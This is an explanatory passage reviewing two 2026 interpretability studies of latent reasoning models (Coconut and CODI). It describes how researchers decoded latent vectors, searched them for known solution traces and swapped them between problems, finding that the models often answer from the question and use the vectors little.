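Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, built on GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with a billion weights. Each used six latent vectors per problem. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the answers to two sets of logic puzzles almost never changed, even with no latent vectors at all. Earlier work had attributed Coconut's success on these puzzles to searching many paths at once. But when the researchers trained single models to answer the puzzles either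 immediately or after latent reasoning, the two modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the earlier advantage probably came from the training data.

The models did need some of their latent vectors to solve arithmetic problems. To decode the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each one through the language model's own output layer and took the ten highest-scoring tokens. For a problem solved by 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the decoded tokens included 30, 40 and 70 in that order. They then searched the decoded numbers for complete known solutions, called gold reasoning traces.

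The method found at least one gold trace for 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24–36% of incorrectly answered ones. The best of five solutions taken from other problems matched only 2–8% of the time, so the method doesn't find a solution in any set of numbers. However, the search could take starting numbers from the question itself. When it could not, the rate fell to 8–17% for three of the four models. Those models generally encoded the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

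Searching for known solutions can't explain an unexpected mistake, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also reconstructed steps without a gold trace. They guessed a calculation that would give the decoded number, changed one of its inputs in the question, and checked whether the decoded number changed as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, this gave a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates were much lower for wrong answers. The checks show that the vectors respond to the question as the proposed calculation predicts, but not that the answer depends on the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses the traces they found.

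Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, changed the vectors directly. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed 21.5–24.1%, so the vectors can influence the output. But one of these edits followed the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely, and such an edit could work even if the vector did not originally represent a reasoning step.

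In a more demanding test, Chang and colleagues moved the whole sequence of vectors from one problem to another. If the sequence contained the plan for a solution, the answer should often have changed. It changed in 2.5% of cases, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning instead. They still describe the result as effective transfer of a plan, because a separate measure of movement towards the other problem's answer was higher for the vectors (48.3%) than for the text (30.0%). The low rate of changed answers suggests that these models often get their answers from the question and make little use of the vectors.

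Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors decode easily into familiar steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from written language.
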